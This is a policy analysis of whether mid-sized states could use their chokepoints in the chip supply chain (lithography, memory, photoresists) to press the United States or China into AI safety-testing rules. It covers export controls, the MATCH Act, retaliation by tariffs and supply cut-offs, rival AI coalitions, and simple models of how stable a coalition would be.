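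In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan tested its position in chemicals by requiring individual licences for exports of photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and one other material to South Korean companies. Japan didn't ban the exports, but the threat of a ban led South Korea to build up its own producers, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than 80 per cent between 2018 and 2020.

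Photoresist was harder to replace, and South Korea still buys much of it from Japan. But Samsung reportedly found some in Belgium, where the Japanese company JSR had a joint venture. Japan's licensing rules did not stop the Belgian factory from exporting. A coalition could close that gap by including both countries.

Buyers can also prepare in advance. Chipmakers normally test a new chemical for months before using it in production, so a supplier that has already passed those tests is much more useful in an emergency. The American Enterprise Institute recommends approving second suppliers in advance, holding reserves and building some new capacity to reduce China's leverage over American chipmaking (*No Gas, No Chips*, 2026). The same measures would reduce a coalition's leverage, and open threats from the coalition would encourage companies to pay for them.

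High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shows why a coalition should look at a country's share of a market as well as a company's. SK hynix had 64 per cent of the HBM market in mid-2025 and 50 per cent a year later. In the third quarter of 2026 it probably fell behind Samsung, with estimated sales of $7.6 billion against Samsung's $8.7 billion, according to Bernstein figures in Kwon (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Customers could evidently move much of their business from one to the other within a year. But both companies are South Korean, so the country's share hardly depends on which of them leads. HBM also has no obvious fourth supplier. It is a form of DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, and the three companies that make it had 87 per cent of all DRAM sales in that quarter, according to figures in Park (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가*.

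### Why a central position is not enough

The best-known theory of this kind of power comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Farrell and fellow political scientist Abraham Newman. Global trade, finance and communications run through networks, many of which have a few hubs that carry most of the traffic. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the *chokepoint effect*. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the *panopticon effect*. But it can do either only if it has suitable institutions at home.

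One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian organisation that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used legal orders to get records from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia. In 2012, the EU required SWIFT to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks, after members of the US Congress threatened SWIFT with penalties. SWIFT was headquartered in Belgium, but the United States had a financial intelligence system, sanctions laws and officials who knew how to use them.

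A government that wants to control chip exports needs a law that lets it refuse a licence, experts who can tell one machine from another, and customs officers who can catch false paperwork. The United States has all three, and its rules also cover some equipment made abroad with American technology. Mid-sized states have been building similar systems, mostly for use against China. Japan, for example, added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in 2023.

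Mid-sized states may not always know what they control, and an export official can't withhold a packaging material that no ministry has noticed. When Liu and Turobov compared their 137 elements with 117 policy documents, a third of the elements did not appear in any document. Four elements, including public subsidies and data, accounted for a third of all references.

Governments that control a bottleneck also need a reason to use it. In *経済安全保障における「重要度」をどう見定めるか*, a guide for American and allied officials, Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki (2026) argue that a list of bottlenecks does not show which ones matter most or how likely anyone is to exploit them. They ask whether a supplier's government has both the ability and a motive to exploit its position, whether a rival could coerce a weaker supplier, and how quickly markets would adapt. The Netherlands has had little motive to cut off American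 chipmakers. A treaty could give it one, but only if the other members convinced it that they would share the losses.

Farrell now warns that when everyone tries to use chokepoints, everyone becomes less secure. Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to treat their suppliers as leverage, because that would invite a confrontation. It would prefer that both sides recognise that they depend on each other. This is good advice for a coalition that mainly wants reliable access to American chips, but a coalition that needs to enforce a rule may not be able to follow it.

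### Why Taiwan could hardly sign

TSMC's factories make Taiwan the most important place in the chain, and Taiwanese law lets the government control what those factories export. In September 2025, the government announced that 47 kinds of chip products would need approval before export to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there. It suspended the plan within days, but had shown that it could restrict chip exports.

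Only about a dozen states have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The UN gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971. Trade statistics also reflect this lack of recognition. World Trade Atlas uses a dataset that puts Taiwan's exports under "Other Asia, nes" ("not elsewhere specified"). That category had the largest share of world integrated circuit exports in 2024, at 23.9 per cent.

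Most treaties are open only to states. If the UN Secretary-General kept the official copy of an AI treaty, as is common, the UN would not accept Taiwan's ratification. A coalition could ask one of its own members to keep it instead, but each member would then have to decide whether Taiwan's signature was worth a dispute with Beijing. International law leaves some room for a binding agreement with Taiwan, because under Article 3 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, agreements between states and other subjects of international law can still have legal force.

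Taiwan has joined international agreements in several ways without being widely recognised as a state. It belongs to the WTO as a "separate customs territory", because the WTO admits territories that run their own trade policy. It takes part in the commission that manages tuna fishing in the western Pacific as a "fishing entity", after signing a separate arrangement to follow the rules. It also has trade agreements with New Zealand and Singapore, neither of which recognises it. An AI treaty could copy any of these approaches, for instance by opening membership to customs territories.

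Taiwan could also stay outside the treaty and pass the same rules as domestic law. It could not join the Montreal Protocol but adopted its rules this way, partly to avoid the trade bans on non-parties. This would be the easiest course for an AI coalition, but Taiwan would have no vote on the rules, and members could not use the treaty to make Taiwan follow them. The arrangement would also depend on Taiwan's government, which relies on the United States for weapons and is therefore unlikely to cut off supplies to American companies.

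### The smallest groups that could stop production

How many jurisdictions would have to act together to stop the production of advanced AI chips? The answer depends on how quickly they want it to stop and how complete the stoppage has to be. Judging by the shares above, the smallest groups are:

- **Taiwan alone**, which could stop most production almost at once. TSMC's American factories would be left, as would two competitors. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips to market before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But advanced factories are already short of capacity, and customers would have to adapt their designs to a different production process.
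- **South Korea alone**, which could remove about 83 per cent of high-bandwidth memory. Adding Japan and Taiwan, where Micron makes most of its memory, would remove nearly all of it.
- **Japan alone**, which could withhold photoresists and the machines that apply them. Photoresist spoils within months, so factories cannot store enough to last for years. Suppliers in Belgium, South Korea and elsewhere would make up some of the shortage.
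- **The Netherlands or Germany alone**, which could stop the supply of new EUV machines. This would mainly limit growth, unless the Netherlands also stopped ASML from maintaining the machines already in use.

The United States could do it alone too, because chip designers everywhere use American software and most factories use American tools.

South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are the most useful group for an ordinary treaty, which Taiwan probably could not join. Together they could cut off most of the memory immediately, many of the materials within months, and new machines for years. A developer would notice the shortage even if some chips still got through. The cost would be very uneven, though. Bernstein estimates that Samsung and SK hynix together earned $16.3 billion from high-bandwidth memory in the third quarter of 2026. South Korea would lose most of that amount in each quarter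 of a halt.

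## Can that control be used against the United States or China?

The Netherlands and Japan already withhold some chipmaking machines from China. The Netherlands bans the sale of EUV machines, and both countries have restricted older equipment since 2023. They did so to slow Chinese chipmaking, which was also a goal of American policy. No government has offered to lift the restrictions if China accepts a rule on AI, and none has used the same power against the United States.

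### How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict sales to China

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of American equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lost business, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling. Washington pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar rules, and in January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding, the text of which they never published.

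Japan's new licensing rules took effect in July 2023. They do not name China, but they leave it out of the group of about 40 friendly countries and territories to which exporters can ship on easier terms. The Dutch rules followed in September and cover ASML's more advanced *deep ultraviolet* (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. DUV light has a longer wavelength, so a factory has to expose the same layer several times to draw the finest patterns. This takes longer and produces more faulty chips.

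Chinese factories stocked up before the rules tightened, and China's share of ASML's machine sales roughly doubled between 2022 and 2023. A coalition that gave a leading producer a deadline for accepting its AI rule would probably cause similar stockpiling.

American law soon went further than Dutch law. In October 2023, the United States began to require its own licences for two older DUV models going to certain Chinese factories, although ASML builds them in the Netherlands. A year later, the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models, citing Dutch security. This also gave it back decisions that the United States had started to make.

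### How American law reaches a machine built in the Netherlands

The United States claims *extraterritorial control* over many foreign goods, meaning legal control over goods or firms abroad. Its main tool is the *foreign direct product rule*, which covers things made abroad with American technology. The US export control agency summarises the versions in force in August 2024 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024). For an AI chip from Taiwan, the rule works like this:

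1. An American company uses American technology to make an etching machine. The machine is a "direct product" of that technology.
2. A Taiwanese factory installs the machine. Because the machine is essential to production, the rule can also cover the chips that the factory makes with it.
3. The rule applies only to listed types of chip and listed destinations or buyers. A powerful AI processor going to China meets both conditions.
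4. If the seller knows where the processor is going, it needs an American licence, even if the chip never enters the United States.

In December 2024, the agency extended this reasoning to chipmaking machines. A Dutch lithography machine contains ordinary chips that control its moving parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) presumes that every factory that makes such chips uses at least one American tool. Even one chip inside the machine is therefore a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping the machine to a listed Chinese buyer.

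The agency generally exempted exports from certain allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. It reasoned that the exempted countries' governments could themselves control the machines, but Washington can withdraw the exemption.

The rule forbids sales but cannot compel them, so it would not stop the Dutch government from blocking the sale of a machine to Intel. It limits what a coalition can promise China, because Washington may forbid a sale the coalition is willing to allow.

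### What the suppliers need from the United States

ASML can't build its machines without American parts. Its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego, where American export law applies. If the Dutch government blocked a delivery to Intel, Washington could block the light sources, and ASML would soon have trouble supplying anyone. SK hynix depends on American customers, above all Nvidia, which buy most of its memory.

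Several suppliers also depend on the United States for their defence. The US has tens of thousands of troops in Japan and South Korea, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. Japan and South Korea have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. A South Korean president who considered halting memory exports over a safety test would have to think about the country's defence against North Korea as well as its trade with Nvidia.

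Mid-sized states also need foreign compute and models. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) expects that if the leading producers reserve the best of these for trusted partners, mid-sized states will need a place in a partner's supply chain so important that the partner would harm itself too much by cutting them off. This is a defensive use of a chokepoint, since it gives the supplier some protection without first cutting anyone off.

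*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls such countries *technological swing states*, after the American states that decide presidential elections. They have real technical capacity and are not firmly tied to either Washington or Beijing. Tran describes their power, which comes from being useful to both sides and keeping both uncertain, as "substantial yet non-coercive".

South Korea is Tran's example of delay and hedging. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, by Tran's figures, but it relies on the United States for technology and defence. After the American controls of 2022, it obtained permission for Samsung and SK hynix to keep bringing American tools into their Chinese factories. Tran counts this as a success for hedging because it gave the companies time to adjust. But Washington still controlled that permission, and after 2025 it replaced the standing arrangement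 with approval for one year at a time.

If Tran is right, an embargo would be hard to organize, and South Korea would be one of the last countries to sign a treaty to withhold supplies. A swing state has influence because it has not committed itself, and such a treaty would commit it.

The argument is more helpful for a testing rule. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers, so Tran expects authority to pass to institutions that certify and audit models. A country that both leading producers trust could run some of those institutions. Tran presents this as a pattern that fits South Korea, Singapore and India, the three countries studied, but does not claim to have shown that it causes influence.

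### A year without new chips

If the suppliers acted anyway and no new AI chips reached American developers for a year, those developers would lose the yearly growth in compute, which is 3.3-fold worldwide, but they would keep finding ways to do more with the chips they already had. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that *algorithmic efficiency* improves about sixfold a year, which means that training a model to a given level of ability takes about a sixth of the computing operations it took a year earlier.

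Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of progress called *effective compute*. In a normal year it grows about 20-fold (3.3 × 6). Without new chips, it would still grow sixfold. At the normal pace, sixfold growth takes about seven months, so a year-long embargo would delay developers by about five months.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary a great deal. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range from threefold to 60-fold a year.

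| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth with new chips | Growth without new chips | Normal progress made in a year without new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 3-fold | About 6 months |
| 6-fold | 20-fold | 6-fold | About 7 months |
| 60-fold | 198-fold | 60-fold | About 9 months |

The table probably understates the damage, because researchers need chips to discover better methods. If a shortage of chips for experiments cut the yearly gain from sixfold to threefold, developers would make only about four and a half months of normal progress. They could protect their research by taking chips away from customers, but would then lose revenue.

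The largest training runs use a small share of the world's compute. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent growth in models' abilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

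If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 32,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. The world already has the equivalent of 17.1 million, enough for more than 500 such runs at once. A halt to new chips therefore could not stop developers from training frontier models. It could hold back everything else they do with chips, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. (Kaplan's figures also mean that a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss most of those Claude models.)

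An embargo also becomes less effective each year, because the same result takes fewer chips and small numbers of chips are much harder to block. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and efficiency improves sixfold each year, the same result would take about 17,000 chips next year, 2,800 the year after and fewer than 500 the year after that.

This is one reason Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, thinks governments are losing their ability to restrain AI. The paper builds on the 2025 proposal for a treaty led by the United States and China. It argues that governments should keep the chip supply chain concentrated, since a few factories are easier to watch than many. It also argues that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and no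 government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

Barnett wants the United States and China to use the chip supply chain together to track chips and enforce limits on training, which is very different from a coalition using it against them. But the point about timing also applies to a coalition, whose position in the supply chain will give it more influence in 2027 than in 2030.

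### What each producer could replace

China has been preparing for an embargo for years. According to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require. But they may be slower than foreign machines, and Chinese companies could not immediately replace every Japanese one.

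Lithography is China's main weakness. The chipmaker SMIC makes its most advanced chips with ASML's DUV machines, exposing the finest layers several times. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China may get from prototype to mass production faster than ASML did, partly because it can hire people who have already used EUV.

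The United States is replacing a different part of the supply chain. TSMC began making Nvidia's AI processors in Arizona in 2025, Intel makes advanced chips there too, and Samsung has been building a factory in Texas. Micron expects its first new memory factory in Idaho to start production in 2027. As these factories grow, American developers will depend less on Taiwan and South Korea.

The new factories in Arizona still need Dutch machines, German mirrors and Japanese photoresist. Moving production there from Taiwan therefore weakens Taiwan's leverage over American developers but leaves Dutch and Japanese leverage about as strong as before. That leverage may even become easier to use, because the Netherlands could refuse a machine to an Arizona factory without cutting off supplies to the rest of the world.

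### What a coalition could hold over China

Dutch and Japanese companies still sell some older machines to China and service the ones they have already sold, even in factories that make advanced chips. American companies are no longer allowed to service equipment in those factories, according to ChinaTalk. If the Netherlands and Japan also banned this servicing, the effect could come much sooner than with a ban on new machines.

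ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers in customers' factories full time to calibrate the machines and replace worn parts. Some experts told ChinaTalk that without this work the machines would all stop within a year. ChinaTalk is more doubtful because most of the engineers are Chinese and live in China, and the factories could hire them.

Parts would be harder to replace than people. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser, which usually comes from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply one, and unauthorised copies of other parts are common in the industry. But if ASML's machines stopped working, China might be unable to make advanced chips for some years, according to ChinaTalk. Nothing else that mid-sized states could withhold from China would do as much damage.

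Countries that make chipmaking equipment may lose this leverage to Washington. In April 2026, U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The bill would give these countries 150 days to match American controls, including a ban on servicing machines in listed Chinese factories. The U.S. government could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. If a country did not comply, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's exports, using much the same reasoning as the foreign direct product rule.

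The bill would also take away the coalition's ability to offer China a deal. Suppose accepting a safety test would leave China worse off by 2 units, and keeping its machines in service is worth 5. If the Netherlands can promise to continue servicing in return for the test, China gains 3 by accepting. Under the bill, servicing at the listed factories would have to stop whatever China did about AI. If the Netherlands adopted the ban and later relaxed it as a reward, the US Commerce Department would have to reimpose American controls within 60 days of establishing that the Netherlands had done so. China would therefore lose 2 by accepting the test.

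The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill, mainly to protect its right to decide its own exports. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten repeated the criticism in Paris beside French President Emmanuel Macron.

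IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. ASML would lose the same business if a coalition itself stopped the sales and servicing, so the Dutch government would be reluctant to carry out the threat.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026 (FYI, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). By December, the act's supporters had tied it to the annual defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the act too broad and thought it might have to wait until the next year.

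If the bill fails, a coalition could still make servicing conditional on an AI rule. It would have to apply a similar condition to the United States, or China could reasonably say that the coalition was enforcing American policy. Even then, the threat would affect China's future supply of chips but not the models it has already trained. To protect that supply, China might accept a modest demand, such as an independent test before release. It is much less likely to give up frontier AI, because it is trying to escape foreign control over its chips.

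### What a coalition could hold over the United States

A total embargo on American developers would be very hard to carry out. Most of their chips come from Taiwan, so the Netherlands would have to stop servicing machines in TSMC's factories there as well as those in Arizona and Oregon. That would also deprive Canada, Japan and the Netherlands itself of chips. Because the suppliers depend so much on Washington, a threat to impose one isn't believable.

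A coalition could try a narrower rule modelled on the American one. Its members would keep selling machines, memory and chemicals on condition that nobody passed the resulting AI chips to a developer that refused the safety test. Japanese photoresist could go to TSMC, and TSMC could sell processors to Nvidia, but Nvidia could not sell them to that developer. Members would need new laws to impose this condition and inspectors to trace the chips. If Washington ordered Nvidia to ignore the condition, the company would have to choose between obeying its own government and keeping its suppliers.

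A memory shortage would make a narrow refusal cheaper, because a supplier that turned one buyer away could sell to another. SK hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold all its output for 2026. If Samsung refused a $1 billion order because the chips were meant for a developer without a certificate, and sold the same memory elsewhere for $980 million, it would lose only $20 million. The developer could not easily get the chips from anyone else. This advantage lasts only as long as the shortage, and Samsung and SK hynix are already adding capacity.

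The suppliers would also have to act together. If South Korea imposed the condition alone, Micron could sell memory to the developers that South Korea refused. Japan and Taiwan could block most of those sales, since Micron makes much of its memory there, but they will gradually be able to block less as Micron's factory in Idaho produces more.

Allies have successfully resisted American export controls before. In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies, including subsidiaries of American ones, from working on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union. According to ChinaTalk, Western European governments ordered the companies to continue, and the United States withdrew the sanctions within months. But refusing to obey an American order is a much smaller step than making demands of Washington. Those governments also saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply. Governments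 would probably need to feel as strongly about untested AI models to take a comparable risk, and so far few have acted as if they do.

Mid-sized states therefore probably cannot make the United States accept a testing rule by withholding supplies. They have a better chance with conditions that Washington partly wants for itself. Barnett recommends that new AI chips carry a tamper-resistant mechanism that reports their location and that nobody can switch off. South Korea and Japan could ask for this as a condition of supplying memory and materials. The mechanism would help the United States catch smugglers who take Nvidia's chips to China. If the coalition received the same data, it would learn where the largest groups of chips are. It would need that information to check whether anyone was training an undeclared model.

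## How do leading producers push back, and what can a coalition do about it?

Besides refusing to sign, leading producers can tax the exports of a coalition's members, cut off their supplies, offer some of them a separate deal, or set up a rival group. The United States and China have used all four methods since 2012, though mostly in disputes that had little to do with AI.

### Tariffs and blocked orders

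From January 2012, the European Union required every airline to hold permits for the carbon emissions of its flights to and from EU airports. An Air China flight from Beijing to Frankfurt needed permits for the whole journey, although most of it lay outside Europe. American airlines had challenged the law in the EU's highest court and lost. Most airlines then complied, and by May only ten airlines, all Chinese or Indian, had failed to report their emissions.

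The airlines' governments were much less willing. In February, China forbade its airlines to take part. That same month, more than 20 states met in Moscow and agreed on a list of possible countermeasures. Airbus said China was also holding up aircraft orders worth about $12 billion. In September, the US Senate passed a bill that would let the government forbid American airlines to comply.

On 12 November 2012, the European Commission proposed suspending the rule for flights between Europe and the rest of the world, to give the UN's aviation body time to agree on a global scheme. In 2016 that body adopted a weaker scheme, which mainly makes airlines pay to offset growth in their emissions. The EU continued to charge for flights within Europe, including those of foreign airlines. In 2023 it extended the suspension to the end of 2026.

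The EU therefore gave up the part of its law that reached furthest abroad and kept the part that applied within Europe. An AI coalition should probably expect to give up rules on how a developer runs its data centres in Texas, which resemble the charge on the Beijing flight, and to keep tests required before sale in Europe, which are closer to the charge on a flight from Paris to Rome.

China's pressure also affected some countries more than others. Greece had no aircraft orders to lose comparable to those at stake for France, Germany, Spain and Britain, where Airbus mainly builds its aircraft. Airbus joined several airlines in asking those four governments to stop the dispute.

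American pressure over digital taxes was quicker. Canada had passed a 3 per cent tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, President Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Canada withdrew it two days later, and the talks resumed. On 1 August, the United States nevertheless raised its tariff from 25 to 35 per cent on Canadian goods not covered by the two countries' trade agreement with Mexico. Britain kept its similar tax, but a tariff was far more dangerous to Canada than to Britain because about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States in 2024.

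Washington has since applied the same pressure to regulation. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules. In December, the US trade representative named European companies that might face fees or restrictions if the EU continued to regulate American ones. The list included the software company SAP and the AI developer Mistral.

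In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The administration kept its policy and turned to a different law. The trade representative said the same day that new investigations under that law would probably cover digital taxes and discrimination against American technology companies.

### Cutting off supplies

China can put similar pressure on importers through rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. The requirement applied to every destination, so carmakers in Europe and Japan ran short too, and some stopped production lines.

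On 9 October, China announced that it would require licences for five more metals and for foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value. The second rule worked much like the American foreign direct product rule. After Trump met President Xi Jinping on 30 October, China suspended the October measures for a year but kept the April licence requirements.

The dispute over Nexperia shows how such a threat can affect a single mid-sized state. Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions because it feared that Wingtech would move technology and production to China. On 4 October, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory.

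Nexperia makes simple, cheap components, and it produces most of the wafers for them in Europe. But about 70 per cent of the finished chips went through the Chinese factory for packaging. Carmakers had few approved substitutes, and within weeks Honda had to cut production in North America. China allowed exports again in November, after Trump and Xi met, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese branches kept fighting over control of the company.

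The Netherlands controls the world's only supply of EUV machines but did not use it to settle the dispute. A deal between the two leading producers restored the supply that the dispute had cut off, and the Dutch government was not at their meeting. A mid-sized state's strongest chokepoint may be of little use in a sudden dispute, because a halt to new machines takes years to hurt, while a missing diode can stop a car factory in weeks.

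The United States showed in June 2026 that it can cut off AI models too. A directive barring foreign users led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. According to the Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. The order barred even Anthropic's non-American staff. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

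The order came five days before G7 leaders met the heads of the main AI companies in Évian, France. Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger in frontier models, but he criticised the order as "strictly nationalist". Anthropic said it did not think the restrictions were warranted.

The order was a security measure, not a punishment for any country's rules, so it is weak evidence that Washington would cut off a coalition. It also hurt the United States, whose own citizens lost both models. An order to block users by country would spare Americans and could last much longer. A hospital in Oslo that had built its records system around one of these models would then have to find a replacement, and Norway's government would have to decide how many such replacements it would accept to keep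 a testing rule.

### Separate deals

A leading producer can also offer one member something the others do not get. In 2025, the United States negotiated separately with Britain, Japan, South Korea, the EU and several Southeast Asian countries, each of which wanted lower tariffs than its competitors.

Some of these deals limit future technology rules. In November 2025, South Korea promised that its laws on digital services, including rules for online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. Malaysia had gone further in an agreement signed in October, promising not to impose digital services taxes on American companies and to consult Washington before making a digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement would endanger essential American interests. If a coalition invited Malaysia to join a binding AI treaty, the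 United States could claim that the consultation clause applied.

The deals may give their signatories less security than they expected. In January 2026, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korea from 15 to 25 per cent because its parliament had not yet approved its deal. As with Canada, a concession did not end the pressure. Governments may therefore come to value separate deals less, although one facing a tariff next month may still prefer an unreliable deal to no deal.

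### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Both leading producers now have their own groups. Washington launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. Early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. Ten more, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Every mid-sized state that could help halt the production of advanced chips is therefore a member, and Taiwan has endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement.

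The group's declaration is not binding. Science|Business reported that when a journalist asked in December 2025 what members would have to do, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, gave few details beyond sharing information. Julia Hess, a researcher at the Berlin think tank Interface, told the same outlet that it looked like "a largely symbolic gesture". She also thought the United States was pressing the EU to relax its regulation in return for a place in the group. The EU joined six months later with the AI Act's rules for frontier models still in force, so the pressure had not fully succeeded.

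Members have gradually been asked to do more. In November 2026, ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The signatories listed in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) include Japan and South Korea but not the Netherlands, Germany or the EU.

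China's group, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), rests on a treaty that 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones among the signatories. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that eight more states, including Vietnam and Iran, signed at the end of July. According to a Xinhua report of 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the treaty.

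WAICO says it will promote beneficial, safe and fair AI, emphasizing practical cooperation and training in developing countries. China has also promised these countries 5,000 research projects over five years. None of the main chip-supplying states has joined WAICO.

The WAICO treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. Its council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that a few early members could therefore make decisions before most signatories have ratified. With three members, two are enough to hold a meeting and, if they agree, to decide for the organisation. Even if all 38 signatories ratify, a meeting needs only 26 members, and 18 votes at that meeting would carry a decision. A state that wants WAICO to adopt a strict safety test, or to reject a lenient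 one, has good reason to ratify early.

The US has considered making countries choose between Pax Silica and another AI coalition. A draft State Department letter says that membership of Pax Silica cannot be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent (*US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, The Jerusalem Post). Kazakhstan was the only country then known to belong to both groups.

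The letter doesn't name China, and Brookings thinks its wording is broad enough to cover a group of mid-sized states with no connection to China. Pax Silica gives the United States no legal power to stop Japan from joining a testing treaty. But Japan would have to weigh the treaty against its access to joint projects and perhaps against American goodwill on other matters.

### Why aiming at one member works

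In the ten-state example, nine states adopted the testing rule without the leading producer, penalised outsiders, and got 5.5 each. A member that left would still benefit from the other eight states' tests but would face their penalties, so it would get 4, which is 1.5 less than if it stayed.

Suppose the producer can inflict a total loss of 4 and stops punishing any state that leaves the coalition. If it punishes all nine members equally, each loses about 0.44 and still gets 5.06, so they all stay. If it imposes the whole loss on Canada, Canada gets 1.5 by staying and 4 by leaving. Canada therefore leaves, and the producer can turn to the next member.

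| Members | Each gets by staying | Each gets by leaving | Loss that drives out one target | Total loss needed if all share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each departure makes the next one easier to bring about, until at six members, the tipping point, a state loses nothing by leaving.

If the nine agree in advance to share any loss, the producer needs 13.5 to break the coalition instead of a little over 1.5, but its limit is 4. Sharing also benefits the other members, who would each pay 0.44 to compensate Canada but lose 1 if Canada left.

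Members would still be tempted to let others pay, so the coalition would need to collect the money before a dispute began. It would also need to agree on what counts as a loss. Customs records can show how much a tariff has cut Canada's steel exports. But no fund could compensate South Korea for the departure of American troops, and some members will fear that kind of loss more than any tariff.

Sharing losses doesn't help much against a reward, either. If the producer offers Canada 2 to leave, Canada gains by accepting, so there is no loss to share. The other members could match the offer, but then each of them would have a reason to seek an offer of its own.

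### Answering together

Compensation makes retaliation less effective, and a joint response makes it more expensive. Suppose driving Canada out of the coalition is worth 2 to the producer and imposing tariffs on Canada costs it 1, for a net gain of 1. If all nine members automatically respond with tariffs that cost the producer 0.25 each, its total cost rises to 3.25 and it does better to leave Canada alone.

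The coalition's response has to be automatic because each member would rather stay out of a dispute once it begins. But governments dislike giving up the choice to stay out, and an automatic response to a misunderstanding could start a trade war nobody wanted. At least one proposed AI treaty nevertheless includes joint escalation. A coalition could reduce the danger by making the first step small and letting a majority of members halt the later ones.

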